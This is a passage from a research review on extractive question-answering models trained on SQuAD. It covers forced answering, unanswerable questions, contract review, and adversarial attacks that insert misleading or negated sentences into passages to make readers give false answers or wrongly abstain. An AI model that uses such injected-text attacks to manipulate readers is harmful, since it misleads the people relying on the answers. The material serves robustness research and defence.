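For RoBERTa and SpanBERT, that remainder is strangely large, at 8.0 and 7.3 points. Forcing added only 6.6 and 5.5 points on the original passages, and a misleading sentence should make those questions harder. Partial credit could account for some of the difference. If a model gave an answer with an F1 of 40% on the original passage but abstained when the misleading sentence was added, forcing could recover that 40%.

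### Why forced v2 readers beat v1 readers

The experiment supports two conclusions. First, forcing an answer recovers false abstentions, which should hold for any reader that abstains too often. Second, training on unanswerable questions made the forced reader more robust than a v1 reader. Under attack, the forced v2 readers beat the v1 readers by 5.8 points (BERT), 4.6 (RoBERTa) and 7.2 (SpanBERT). Both kinds of reader answered every question in this comparison, so the v2 readers must have ranked the spans better when a misleading sentence was present.

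The two effects arise mostly on different questions. On questions where the attack made the v2 readers abstain, their forced answers were worse than the v1 readers' answers for BERT and RoBERTa, and only slightly better for SpanBERT. The v2 readers' lead over v1 therefore comes almost entirely from the other questions. Comparing the readers on the first set of questions is somewhat unfair to the v2 readers, because the set was chosen by where they abstained.

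The lead is unlikely to be due to chance, although Tran and colleagues report only one score per reader and test. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained BERT ten times on SQuAD 1.1 with different random seeds. The standard deviation of its F1 was 0.13 on the ordinary questions and 0.48 on the original AddOneSent set. For XLNet, another language model of the time, it was 0.39 and 0.94. They traced this kind of instability largely to test items that resemble each other. If two similar sentences follow the same passage, a reader tends to get both questions right or both wrong. If scores varied as much as XLNet's did on AddOneSent, the difference between two readers would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the smallest lead is more than three times that.

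Tran and Kretchmar also reproduced part of the result in 2024. They trained v2 readers from the same three models, five times each, and let them abstain, but did not repeat the forced test. The readers' average scores were within 0.4 points of the 2023 figures on the original passages and 1 to 3 points lower under attack.

Which feature of SQuAD 2.0 produced the robustness is less clear. The v2 readers also had about 50% more training examples, because SQuAD 2.0's training set has nearly 43,000 more questions than SQuAD 1.1's. But they did not outperform the v1 readers on the original passages, as they should have if the extra examples had simply made them better readers.

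Models trained on SQuAD 2.0 cannot have learned to recognise the AddSent attack itself, because the dataset contains no added misleading sentences. Jia and Liang did train BiDAF on such sentences, and its F1 under AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. But its F1 was only 39.2 when the misleading sentence came at the start of the passage and used different fake answers. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and a small set of fake answers.

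Training without unanswerable questions can also produce this robustness. Tran and Kretchmar also trained v1 readers on passages with a second, invented answer inserted, and they counted both answers as correct. Under attack, these readers scored 70.5 (BERT), 75.9 (RoBERTa) and 75.1 (SpanBERT), about level with the forced v2 readers of 2023.

### Results on five other datasets

Tran and colleagues also tested the six readers on five datasets from MRQA 2019, a competition on how well readers handle unfamiliar kinds of questions and text. None of the readers had been trained on these datasets. The table gives the average F1 over the three models.

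| Dataset | Source of the questions | v1 | Forced v2 | v1, attacked | Forced v2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Google searches | 60.6 | 59.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| HotpotQA | Crowd workers | 65.1 | 58.6 | 46.1 | 43.2 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia quizzes | 62.2 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 |
| SearchQA | The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 27.1 | 30.3 | 24.2 | 29.0 |
| NewsQA | Crowd workers | 57.7 | 57.5 | 46.7 | 49.6 |
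| Average | | 54.5 | 53.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

The pattern from SQuAD also appears on the other datasets, but it is weaker. Forced v2 readers were 0.8 points behind on the original passages and 3.0 points ahead under attack, while their lead under attack on SQuAD averaged 5.9 points. They were ahead under attack in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset.

The worst exception is SpanBERT on HotpotQA, where the v2 reader scored 51.9 before any attack and the v1 reader 66.2. BERT and RoBERTa show the usual v2 lead under attack on that dataset, so the average for HotpotQA is misleading. RoBERTa on SearchQA is a similar outlier in the other direction, where the v1 reader scored 22.8 on the original passages and the v2 reader 33.0. Both outliers could be accidents of a single training run. The overall result does not depend on these two combinations. Without them, the forced v2 readers are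 0.6 points behind the v1 readers on the original passages and 3.6 points ahead under attack.

All the v2 scores in this test come from forced answering, so the test is evidence about robustness but doesn't measure how much forcing added to the scores on the five datasets.

### Forcing a reader that sees one sentence at a time

A second experiment does measure the gain from forcing, but in a different kind of system. Readers trained only on passages with the answer in the first sentence learn to look for it only there, and *Single-Sentence Reader* (Tran and Kretchmar, 2023) tries to correct this. Its system rewrites each sentence to make sense alone, runs the reader on each one separately, and returns the most probable answer. The reader's training included unanswerable questions, made by pairing questions with the wrong sentences, so that it could abstain on irrelevant sentences. If it abstained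 on every sentence, the system returned nothing.

One experiment on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, forced an answer by collecting the reader's two best responses to every sentence and returning the most probable one that was not empty. Averaged over six models, F1 rose from 81.2 to 85.4 on questions whose answer was in the first sentence, and from 73.4 to 76.8 on the rest. This method differs slightly from lowering a threshold because it can also replace an answer that the system would have given anyway, when the second response to one sentence outranks the first response to another.

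Forcing an answer removed some reasonable abstentions. In one example, the question is which team won Super Bowl 50. One sentence in the passage says that the Denver Broncos beat the Carolina Panthers, but only the sentence before it identifies the game. A reader given just the second sentence has good reason to abstain. Forcing it to answer produces the right answer because the experimenters know that the full passage contains one.

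### What the experimenters knew

The same objection applies to the main experiment. Tran and colleagues removed the option to abstain only on questions that the dataset's labels marked as answerable. A deployed reader has no such labels, and a top score for "no answer" doesn't show whether the passage lacks the answer or a misleading sentence caused the abstention. Switching abstention off for every question would remove the correct abstentions as well as the false ones, and these v2 readers had abstained correctly on 72% to 82% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions. The forced RoBERTa's 91.4 therefore estimates its accuracy in use only where something else guarantees that the passage contains an answer.

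Asai and Choi ran a comparable test, called an oracle analysis because it gives a system part of the answer key. For each question, they gave existing readers labels indicating whether the page held an answer and whether that answer was a short span or only a paragraph. F1 for finding the right paragraph rose from 75.8 to 84.6 on Natural Questions and from 65.2 to 78.5 on TyDi QA. This oracle gives more help than forcing does, because it also indicates when to abstain. The gains show how much this information improves F1, but a real system would have to obtain it without the answer key.

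Tran and colleagues still had a good reason to force the v2 readers to answer. They argued that the original comparison had a "built-in bias", because v2 readers carried the "penalty" of an option that was never correct on these questions. A v1 reader cannot wrongly abstain, and its score also depends on every question having an answer. Forcing the v2 reader to answer puts both on the same terms, which is the right way to find out which is better at locating answers.

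The objection therefore limits the finding about recovered abstentions but not the one about robustness. The 2023 paper partly acknowledges this limit by recommending forcing for "settings with only answerable questions". Tran and Kretchmar were more explicit, writing that forcing removes their single-sentence system's ability to recognise unanswerable questions. They called this a trade-off to consider carefully in real-world applications.

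Later work suggests that a reader can get much of the gain under attack without being forced to answer. In 2024, Tran and Kretchmar combined the invented second answers with a new training loss for v2 readers and left the readers free to abstain. Under attack, these readers scored 64.0 (BERT), 71.9 (RoBERTa) and 69.5 (SpanBERT), 11.6 to 15.8 points more than v2 readers with the usual training. On the original passages, they scored 3.7 to 5.8 points less than the usual v2 readers.

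## What does forcing lose when some questions have no answer?

A reader that must always answer scores zero on every unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, however well it ranks spans, because Rajpurkar and colleagues' scoring rule gives credit for those questions only when the reader abstains.

When free to abstain, the three v2 readers that Tran and colleagues trained did so on 72.2% (BERT), 81.7% (RoBERTa) and 76.4% (SpanBERT) of the unanswerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 development set. Forcing them to answer reduces all three figures to zero, while it adds 5.5 to 10.1 points on answerable questions.

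On the whole development set, forcing RoBERTa to answer every question would gain the equivalent of about 390 right answers but turn about 4,860 correct abstentions into wrong answers. Its overall F1 would fall from about 83 to 46, BERT's from 75 to 44, and SpanBERT's from 81 to 46. A program that abstained on every question would score 50. Even a model that got every answerable question right could not beat that score if forced to answer the rest, because the set has 5,945 unanswerable questions and only 5,928 answerable ones.

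### The break-even share

Forcing helps when every question has an answer and does great harm when half of them have none. Somewhere in between is a share of unanswerable questions at which it makes no difference. Call the share of unanswerable questions p, the free reader's score on answerable questions A, its score on unanswerable questions u, and the gain from forcing on answerable questions g. The overall scores are

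free to abstain: (1 − p) × A + p × u

forced: (1 − p) × (A + g)

The second line has no term for unanswerable questions because the forced reader scores zero on them. When the two scores are equal, A cancels out, which leaves (1 − p) × g = p × u, and therefore

p = g / (g + u)

Forcing raises RoBERTa's overall score only if unanswerable questions make up less than 6.6 / (6.6 + 81.7), or about 7.5%, of the total. That is about one unanswerable question for every twelve answerable ones.

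| Model | Passages | Gain from forcing (g) | Score on unanswerable questions (u) | Break-even share (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Original | 10.1 | 72.2 | 12.3% |
| RoBERTa | Original | 6.6 | 81.7 | 7.5% |
| SpanBERT | Original | 5.5 | 76.4 | 6.7% |
| BERT | With misleading sentence | 14.4 | 69.3 | 17.2% |
| RoBERTa | With misleading sentence | 17.1 | 77.9 | 18.0% |
| SpanBERT | With misleading sentence | 16.9 | 75.3 | 18.3% |

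The break-even shares and overall scores above are calculated from published figures. Tran and colleagues reported scores for each kind of question separately and did not test forced readers on a mixture.

On the original passages, BERT has the highest break-even share because its abstentions are the least accurate of the three models. It abstains more often on questions it would otherwise answer well, so forcing gains more. Forcing also loses less, because BERT abstains on fewer of the unanswerable questions. A model that never abstained on an answerable question would have a break-even share of zero.

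These figures may overstate the case for forcing, because a threshold between 0 and full forcing could beat both. If 5% of the questions were unanswerable, for example, a forced RoBERTa would beat RoBERTa at a threshold of 0, but a threshold slightly more lenient than 0 might do better than both. The share of unanswerable questions below which forcing is the best setting is therefore at most 7.5%. It would also be lower if wrong answers were penalized more heavily than abstentions.

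Labelling errors, by contrast, overstate the loss from forcing, because about 7% of the questions labelled unanswerable do have an answer and a forced reader gets no credit for finding it. Even if the forced RoBERTa answered all of these correctly and the free one abstained on all of them, correcting the labels would raise the break-even share only to about 9%.

### Misleading sentences and unanswerable questions

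The lower half of the table uses passages to which Tran and colleagues had added a misleading sentence. Their program built these sentences in much the same way for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. For example, one unanswerable question is "What desert is to the south near Arizona?" In the passage, the deserts are to the east and only the Mexican border is to the south. The program added "The desert of edmonton desert is to the north near Burbank." This leaves the question unanswerable, so the reader should still abstain.

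The attack lowered the free readers' scores on unanswerable questions by 2.9 points (BERT), 3.8 (RoBERTa) and 1.1 (SpanBERT), and their scores on answerable questions by 23 to 27 points. Tran and colleagues found that the small losses on unanswerable questions were the net result of many changes in both directions. The figures below are percentages of all unanswerable questions.

| Model | Abstained both times | Abstained, then answered | Answered, then abstained | Answered both times |
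|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.8 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa | 71.8 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.1 |
| SpanBERT | 65.2 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 13.5 |

On 10% to 11% of the questions, the added sentence turned a correct abstention into a wrong answer. On another 7% to 10%, it made a model abstain after wrongly answering the original question. SpanBERT's responses switched between right and wrong on 21% of the questions, but its score fell by only about one point.

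The changes from wrong to right raise the score on unanswerable questions, but they are hard to count as better reading. The added sentence doesn't make the question less answerable, yet it led the readers to withdraw 27% to 43% of their wrong answers. This fits Tran and colleagues' suspicion that the readers judge answerability mainly from the sentence closest to the question.

The attack made v2 readers give new wrong answers about as often on answerable questions as on unanswerable ones, but it also caused many false abstentions on answerable questions. Tran and colleagues' conclusion that the readers suffer a "similar performance decline" on both kinds of question therefore holds for new wrong answers but understates the total harm on answerable questions.

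The break-even shares rise under attack because forcing turns some of those false abstentions into right answers, while the free readers still abstain on most of the unanswerable questions. RoBERTa's break-even share is slightly uncertain because its published scores are slightly inconsistent. The breakdown above implies a score of 79.0 under attack, but the published overall score is 77.9. Using 79.0 would lower the break-even share from 18.0% to 17.8%.

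Tran and colleagues define robustness as the difference between a reader's scores before and after an attack. A forced reader scores zero on unanswerable questions both times, so it is perfectly robust on them by that measure.

### How often real questions lack an answer

The share of unanswerable questions is far higher than these break-even shares in collections where people ask first and a search then supplies the text. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that annotators of the Natural Questions training data found no answer on the Wikipedia page for 51% of the Google queries, and only a longer answer, such as a paragraph or a table, for another 13%. The remaining 36% had a short answer, but some of these were just "yes" or "no", so a reader that copies short spans has nothing suitable to return for at least 64% of the queries.

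The share of unanswerable questions depends partly on how strict the annotators are. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had 25 people look for an answer to "where is blood pumped after it leaves the right ventricle". Fourteen chose "to the lungs" or part of it, six chose a more precise phrase, and five decided that the page had no adequate short answer. In the development and test sets, five people label each question, and it counts as answerable if at least two find an answer. This more lenient rule lowers the unanswerable share to about 41%, judging by Asai and Choi's report that always predicting the more common label is right 58.9% of the time.

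Even a 41% share of unanswerable queries is far above the break-even shares. If a reader scored as well on these queries as RoBERTa did on the unanswerable ones in SQuAD 2.0, forcing would have to add 57 points on the answerable queries to break even, so the reader would have to be withholding correct answers to more than half of them.

We can reasonably assume a similar score. Asai and Choi give error rates for a Natural Questions reader on several types of unanswerable query, which together imply that it correctly abstained on about 81% of 442 queries. All the annotators considered these queries unanswerable, so they are probably easier than average. The reader did worse on simple factual queries paired with the wrong page, answering 24% of them. For example, someone asked who sang "Angel of My Life", and the search returned a page about a different song, "My Life". The reader answered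 "Billy Joel" with high confidence.

In TyDi QA, 59.9% of the training questions have no answer in their article. Clark and colleagues write that 46% to 82% of questions lack an answer, but in their statistics by language, the share with no answering passage runs from 24% in Arabic to 76% in Kiswahili. They attribute the differences between languages to how much Wikipedia content each has. Even Arabic's 24% is above all six break-even shares, including those under attack.

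Some "no answer" labels are wrong. When experts checked a sample of 200 Finnish and Russian questions, only 85% of these labels were correct. At that rate, the share of TyDi QA questions with no answer would be about 51% instead of 60%. In Natural Questions, Asai and Choi found that the page contained an answer to 8% of the 450 queries they examined that were labeled unanswerable.

Better search could reduce the share further. In the same sample, 25% of the queries were simple factual questions for which the search had not supplied a page with the answer. In the five TyDi QA languages that Asai and Choi examined, such questions made up 50% to 74% of the unanswerable ones. If search found answers to all of these questions, the unanswerable share would fall from about 50% to 38% in Natural Questions, and to between 18% and 32% in the five TyDi QA languages. These shares would still be well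 above the break-even shares of 6.7% to 12.3% on ordinary passages. Better search would not help with many of the remaining queries in Natural Questions, because they are vague or are not really questions.

The share of unanswerable questions was much closer to break-even in NewsQA, whose question writers saw a summary of a news article instead of the full text. Rajpurkar and colleagues report that only 9.5% of these questions were unanswerable, and that some of those labels were wrong too. If the models did as well on NewsQA as on SQuAD, forcing would raise BERT's overall score by about 2 points and lower those of RoBERTa and SpanBERT by about 2. The final NewsQA dataset leaves out the unanswerable questions, so tests on it can show what forcing gains but not what it loses.

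Removing questions labelled unanswerable does not guarantee that the rest have answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify whether the texts supplied with a question contain enough information for a definite answer. They applied it to the questions labelled answerable in Musique, a dataset whose questions require linking two to four facts. Gemini classified 55.4% of them as lacking enough information. It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test examples, so errors are unlikely to account for most of that figure. A forced reader could still score on these questions by happening to pick the answer the dataset lists, but the texts would give a user no good reason to believe that answer.

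### Contract review

Lawyers reviewing a contract often need to know whether it contains a certain kind of clause. *CUAD* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset for this task, built from 510 contracts that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Law students, supervised by experienced lawyers, marked 41 kinds of clause, such as those that name the governing law or restrict one party from criticising the other. Each kind of clause becomes a question, and, as in SQuAD 2.0, the reader must copy the relevant text or return nothing.

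Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ContractEval* that 70% of the more than 4,000 test questions have no relevant clause in the contract. Under SQuAD 2.0's scoring rule, a reader forced to answer every question would score at most 30, while a program that always abstained would score 70.

The SQuAD readers' scores may not carry over to contracts. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026), which studies wrong answers to questions without a relevant clause, warns against comparing its error rates with those from a reading test built differently. But the case against forcing does not depend on such a comparison. When 70% of the questions are unanswerable, forcing has to gain 2.3 points on answerable questions to offset each point that a reader allowed to abstain scores on unanswerable ones. The gain cannot exceed 100 points, so any reader that correctly abstains on at least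 43% of the unanswerable questions scores higher overall if it is free to abstain.

Liu and colleagues told 19 language models to reply "no related clause" if they found nothing relevant in a contract. The results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, give an idea of what happens when a system almost always answers. It never replied "no related clause" when the contract contained a relevant clause, but its published scores imply that it also returned text for roughly 85% of the questions that had none. It often failed to copy the whole clause when there was one, so answering too often only partly explains its low overall score.

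The problem gets worse when a reader cannot process a whole document at once. Some of the contracts run to more than 100 pages, so Hendrycks and colleagues split them into overlapping windows and ran the reader on each one. More than 99% of the resulting examples contained no relevant clause. Readers trained on them in the normal way usually learned to abstain every time, because abstaining was nearly always correct. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore gave the empty examples less weight in training, to roughly balance them with the examples that contained a relevant clause.

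If a model had to return a span from every window, more than 99% of those spans would be wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues instead ignored the "no answer" option and kept only the spans above a confidence cut-off. With the cut-off set to find 80% of the relevant clauses, 44.0% of the spans kept from their best model, DeBERTa-xlarge, were relevant, so a lawyer would have to read about 1.3 irrelevant spans for each relevant one. With the smaller version of BERT, only 8.2% were relevant, or about eleven irrelevant spans for each relevant one.

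Splitting a document has the same effect on questions from ordinary web searches. Even when a Natural Questions page answers the question, a reader that takes the page one paragraph at a time would find no answer in nearly all of its many paragraphs.

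## How can added text make a reader abstain wrongly, and can training prevent it?

Adding a sentence that repeats a question's words but contradicts it can make a v2 reader abstain even though the answer is still in the passage. When Tran and colleagues (2023) added such sentences, their readers lost 57 to 61 points of F1 on answerable questions. Later training methods recover much of that loss but sacrifice some accuracy on ordinary answerable questions.

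### The negation attack

The negation attack tries to make the model abstain, whereas AddOneSent tries to make it give a wrong answer. For the negation attack, a program puts "not" before the first adjective in the question, swaps names and numbers in the real answer for similar ones, and adds the resulting statement to the passage. Tran and Kretchmar print both attacks' sentences for the question about the body of water to the east. AddOneSent's sentence puts the sea "to the west", and the negation attack's sentence puts it "to the not east". The negated sentence keeps every word of the question's description, and the contradiction is easy to spot.

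The negation sentences are clumsy but mostly intelligible. Tran and colleagues checked 100 of them and found that 43 were fluent and meaningful, 49 were meaningful but not fluent, and 8 made no sense. For AddOneSent, 31 made no sense.

The table shows the v2 readers' F1 on answerable questions and the share of those questions where the attack turned a correct answer into an abstention or a wrong answer.

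| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Correct, then abstained | Correct, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.8 | 24.2 | 45.4% | 17.7% |
| RoBERTa | 78.1 | 21.0 | 41.8% | 17.5% |
| SpanBERT | 87.3 | 28.6 | 37.9% | 22.8% |

The scores before the attack differ from those in the paper's main experiment, where BERT had 78.4, RoBERTa 84.8 and SpanBERT 85.8. The BERT and RoBERTa rows look swapped. The remaining small differences could arise because the attack only works on questions with an adjective. Swapping the rows back would not change the overall result. Tran and Kretchmar found nearly the same result in 2024, with the average F1 of their v2 readers falling from 83.3 to 29.7.

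False abstentions were about two to three times as common under this attack as under AddOneSent, where they made up 15% to 21% of the questions. New wrong answers also roughly doubled, from 8–11% to 18–23%. Tran and colleagues did not try the attack on v1 readers or force the v2 readers to answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage a reader without the option to abstain would have avoided.

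### Judging by the closest sentence

Tran and colleagues suspect that v2 readers find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and use only that sentence to predict whether the question has an answer. They would then abstain if that sentence contradicts the question, regardless of what the rest of the passage contains.

SQuAD 2.0 would reward this habit, because many of its unanswerable questions differ only slightly from answerable ones. In *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019) matched 20,240 of its unanswerable questions with answerable ones that point to the same span. For example, "Victoria Department of Education" is the correct answer to "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?" and the tempting wrong answer to a similar question about waste management. Paired questions were only 3.5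 edits apart on average (apparently counted in words), although the researchers chose the closest match when there were several.

The shortcut also depends on SQuAD passages normally answering a question in only one place. A reader that finds a contradiction there rarely needs to check the rest of the passage. The negation attack breaks this pattern by adding a second place that seems to address the question.

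The high number of false abstentions fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a reader might instead compare both sentences and abstain because it cannot choose between them. Tran and Kretchmar (2024) provided stronger evidence by changing the training data.

### Two aims for an attacker

Anyone who can add text to a passage can therefore try to make a reader return a false answer or withhold a true one. Neither attack requires access to the model, but the attacker has to guess roughly what people will ask. Guessing is easy when the questions are standard, as in contract review, but these experiments used Wikipedia paragraphs, so it is unclear how well the attacks would work on contracts.

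Forced answering stops a reader from abstaining wrongly, but the added sentence can still lead it to a wrong answer. The v2 readers' second choices under AddOneSent were wrong about half the time, so an attack meant to hide an answer can instead make a forced reader give a false one. The attacker has a greater advantage when the passage doesn't answer the question, because a forced reader must still return something and the added sentence may contain the most plausible candidate.

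Which outcome is worse depends on the user. An abstention may lead one user to read the passage but convince another that it contains no answer.

### A loss without a "no answer" span

Tran and Kretchmar used a new two-part loss to try to remove both suspected causes of the problem: assuming a single answer and treating "no answer" as a span at the special first token.

The first part keeps the standard cross-entropy for answerable questions. For an unanswerable question, it no longer labels the first token as correct, but gives every one of the n tokens in the sequence the same label, 1/n:

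L_QA = −Σₖ (1/n) log p(k) − Σₖ (1/n) log q(k)

This loss is smallest when the reader gives every token the same probability of being the start of the answer and the same probability of being the end. If the labels were all zero instead, the loss would always be zero and the reader would learn nothing from it.

Equal scores are not enough to signal an abstention, since they could all be high. The second part, called a tagging loss, therefore treats each token as a separate yes-or-no question: is this the start of an answer, and is it the end of one? It converts each score into a probability with the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and for the starts it is

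L_tag = −Σₖ [yₖ log σ(sₖ) + (1 − yₖ) log(1 − σ(sₖ))]

with the same sum added for the ends. Here yₖ is 1 at the start of a correct answer and 0 everywhere else, so for an unanswerable question every label is 0 and training pushes every score down.

The reader then abstains if the highest span score, sᵢ + eⱼ, is below zero. Zero is a meaningful threshold under the tagging loss, but not under the standard loss. If the tagging loss alone determined the scores, each would be the logarithm of the odds that a token starts or ends an answer. A start with a probability of 0.8 would score 1.39 and an end with a probability of 0.3 would score −0.85, for a total of 0.54, so the reader would answer. If the end's probability were only 0.1, the total would be −0.81, and the reader would abstain.

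The two parts could work against each other on unanswerable questions, because the first sometimes raises a low score to make it equal to the others. Tran and Kretchmar show that this cannot keep a score above zero. Training lowers a score when the slope of the loss with respect to that score is positive. The slope of the tagging loss is σ(sₖ), which is at least 1/2 when sₖ is zero or more. The slope of the first part is p(k) − 1/n, which is always above −1/n. They gave the first part a weight of 2 and the tagging loss a weight of 1, and their sequences had 384 tokens, so the total slope is above

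1/2 − 2/384 ≈ 0.495

Every start and end score of zero or more is therefore pushed down. This argument covers only the direct effect on each score. One network produces all the scores, so a change that lowers one can still raise another.

### Training on passages with two answers

The other change was to the data. Tran and Kretchmar gave about 20% of the answerable training questions a second, invented answer and counted both answers as correct. They made each one in three steps:

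1. They paired the question with ten other passages, ran ten trained readers on them, and took the span that the readers returned most often. It had to share little with the real answer (an F1 below 0.2).
2. They had ChatGPT turn the question and the invented answer into a statement.
3. They inserted the statement between two sentences of the original passage, at a random position.

One question asks which General Assembly resolution made genocide a prosecutable act in 1948. The correct answer is the Genocide Convention, but the added sentence names "Resolution 46/3". The added sentence appears at a random position, which matters because a reader could otherwise learn to treat the last sentence differently, as BiDAF did when Jia and Liang trained it on misleading sentences.

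A reader trained this way can no longer rely on the assumption that only one sentence matters. The table shows how each change affected F1, averaged over BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT with five training runs each. The last two columns use answerable questions.

| Training on SQuAD 2.0 | Answerable | Unanswerable | AddOneSent | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 76.1 | 55.4 | 29.7 |
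| New loss | 80.7 | 79.7 | 52.5 | 26.3 |
| New loss and second answers | 78.4 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 62.0 |

With both changes, the average drop under the two attacks fell from 40.7 points to 13.2. Readers trained with only the new loss dropped by 41.3 points, so the improvement came from the second answers. This supports the idea that the single-answer assumption caused the shortcut. The second answers also work without the new loss, at least in the v1 readers described earlier.

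The improvement was uneven. Under the negation attack, the fully retrained SpanBERT scored 70.6 and RoBERTa 65.8, but BERT only 49.5.

Tran and Kretchmar write that their method maintains performance on SQuAD 2.0. The average over answerable and unanswerable questions did stay almost the same, moving from 79.7 to 79.8, but the readers gained 5.0 points on unanswerable questions and lost 4.9 on answerable ones. Each of the method's two changes caused about half of that loss. Standard training therefore scores higher on untampered passages when fewer than about half of the questions are unanswerable.

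A stricter threshold for answering could produce a similar trade-off without retraining, so the gain on unanswerable questions is not by itself evidence of better reading. But a stricter threshold would cause more false abstentions under attack, where the retrained readers scored far higher.

Training a reader to accept invented answers might also teach it to return falsehoods. Tran and Kretchmar tested this by cutting sentences down to the bare answer, so that the passage mentioned the answer without supporting it. F1 was 78.4, compared with 78.8 on the unmodified questions, and they concluded that readers are likely to ignore unsupported answers. The test doesn't cover fluent, false sentences that fully answer the question. Such sentences count as correct in the training data. This is reasonable if the task is to report what a passage says, but it offers no protection against an attacker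 who writes a lie.

### Questions paired with the wrong passage

Learning to abstain on one kind of unanswerable question helps little with another. In *AGent*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) created a second set of unanswerable questions for SQuAD by reusing its existing questions. They matched each question with the ten most similar passages other than its own, which gave 975,520 candidate pairs. They kept the pairs for which at least two of six trained reader models gave an answer, then removed those that seemed answerable. This left 50,404 unanswerable questions, which make up the SQuAD AGent dataset. Three experts judged 6% of a sample of 100 answerable, about the same error rate as in SQuAD 2.0.

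Tran and Kretchmar call these questions information-seeking, which is a little generous because the people who wrote them had seen the original passage. But the pairing of question and passage resembles a search that returns a related page without the answer.

The AGent experiments trained six models on each dataset and tested them on both. Each figure is the average percentage of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained.

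| Training data | SQuAD 2.0 | SQuAD AGent | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 79.2 | 49.4 | 60.6 |
| SQuAD AGent | 29.6 | 81.4 | 78.7 |

Each kind of training prepared the models poorly for the other kind of question. The 49.4 is partly due to how the AGent questions were chosen, because the same six model types helped select questions that readers get wrong. Natural Questions is a fairer test because it played no part in the selection, and AGent training was also better there, by 18 points. However, the scores varied widely between models (standard deviations were about 13 points), and the AGent-trained readers were 3 points worse on the answerable Natural Questions.

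The shortcut could explain this pattern. A reader that abstains when it finds a contradiction will do well on questions that someone has edited to contradict the passage. But a passage from another article often lacks the fact without contradicting the question.

Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with much simpler questions. Their dataset, ACE-whQA, uses single sentences such as "John was born in New York." The question "Where did John marry?" is unanswerable, but the sentence contains a place that a reader might wrongly give as the answer. "When was John born?" should be easier to recognize as unanswerable, because the sentence contains no date or time. The larger BERT model, trained on SQuAD 2.0, abstained on 78.4% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, but on only 20.8% of the unanswerable ACE-whQA questions whose sentence contained an answer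 of the right type and 28.5% of those whose sentence did not.

Sulem and colleagues then trained BERT on MNLI before SQuAD 2.0. In each MNLI sentence pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The abstention rates rose to 46.4% with a tempting candidate and 75.6% without one. When they merged the labels so that BERT learned only to tell contradictions from everything else, the rates were 26.0% and 47.2%. This version still did slightly better than the three-label one on SQuAD 2.0's own unanswerable questions (81.1% against 79.2%). Recognising contradictions was enough for SQuAD 2.0, but the simpler questions also required the reader to recognise when a sentence leaves a question open.

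The 2024 loss function improved transfer to both datasets. The figures are Tran and Kretchmar's averages for readers trained on SQuAD 2.0, again as percentages of unanswerable questions.

| Test questions | Standard | New loss | New loss and second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD AGent | 47.3 | 61.7 | 65.7 |
| ACE-whQA, no candidate of the right type | 60.8 | – | 78.3 |
| ACE-whQA, tempting candidate | 40.2 | – | 54.4 |

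On SQuAD AGent, the training loss produced 14.4 points of the 18.4-point gain, and the second answers produced the other 4.0. The training loss therefore mainly helps with wrong passages, while the second answers help with misleading sentences. The large gain makes the 4.9-point drop on answerable questions easier to justify. If all unanswerable questions were like AGent's, the new training would score higher overall once they made up more than about 21% of all questions, and most of the search-based datasets described earlier exceed that share.

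The ACE-whQA results are less dependable. On questions with a tempting candidate, BERT's abstention rate fell slightly, from 38.7% to 36.6%, while SpanBERT's rose from 24.2% to 60.4%. Even with standard training, Tran and Kretchmar's smaller BERT abstained almost twice as often as Sulem and colleagues' larger one, so the scores seem to depend heavily on training details.

In the opposite direction, the new method helped much less. Readers trained on SQuAD AGent abstained on 27.4% of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with the standard method and 34.1% with the new one. They gained about as much on AGent's own questions, so the gap between the two datasets did not shrink.

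Readers given standard training on AGent are also vulnerable to the negation attack, which cut their F1 from 86.2 to 42.8. AGent contains no questions that people edited to contradict a passage, so SQuAD 2.0's small edits cannot be the whole cause. AGent's answerable questions still have only one answer each. Adding second answers and training with the new loss raised F1 under attack to 62.5.

Misspelled questions can have a similar effect without an attacker. In the AGent experiments, Tran and colleagues introduced typing errors into up to four words of each SQuAD 1.1 question, producing phrases like "What Souh African law". The F1 of a v1 RoBERTa fell from 92.2 to 71.9. A v2 RoBERTa fell from 86.1 to 56.8, and one trained on AGent fell from 88.6 to 34.5. The v1 model cannot abstain, so its loss reflects only the harm to finding an answer. The larger losses of the other two probably come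 from false abstentions, since a misspelled keyword no longer matches the passage and the question then appears unanswerable.

### Keeping an answer after the question has changed

Readers also make the opposite mistake and answer when they should abstain. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) asked a BERT reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. It correctly answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer" in the question, it gave the same answer with a probability of 99%.

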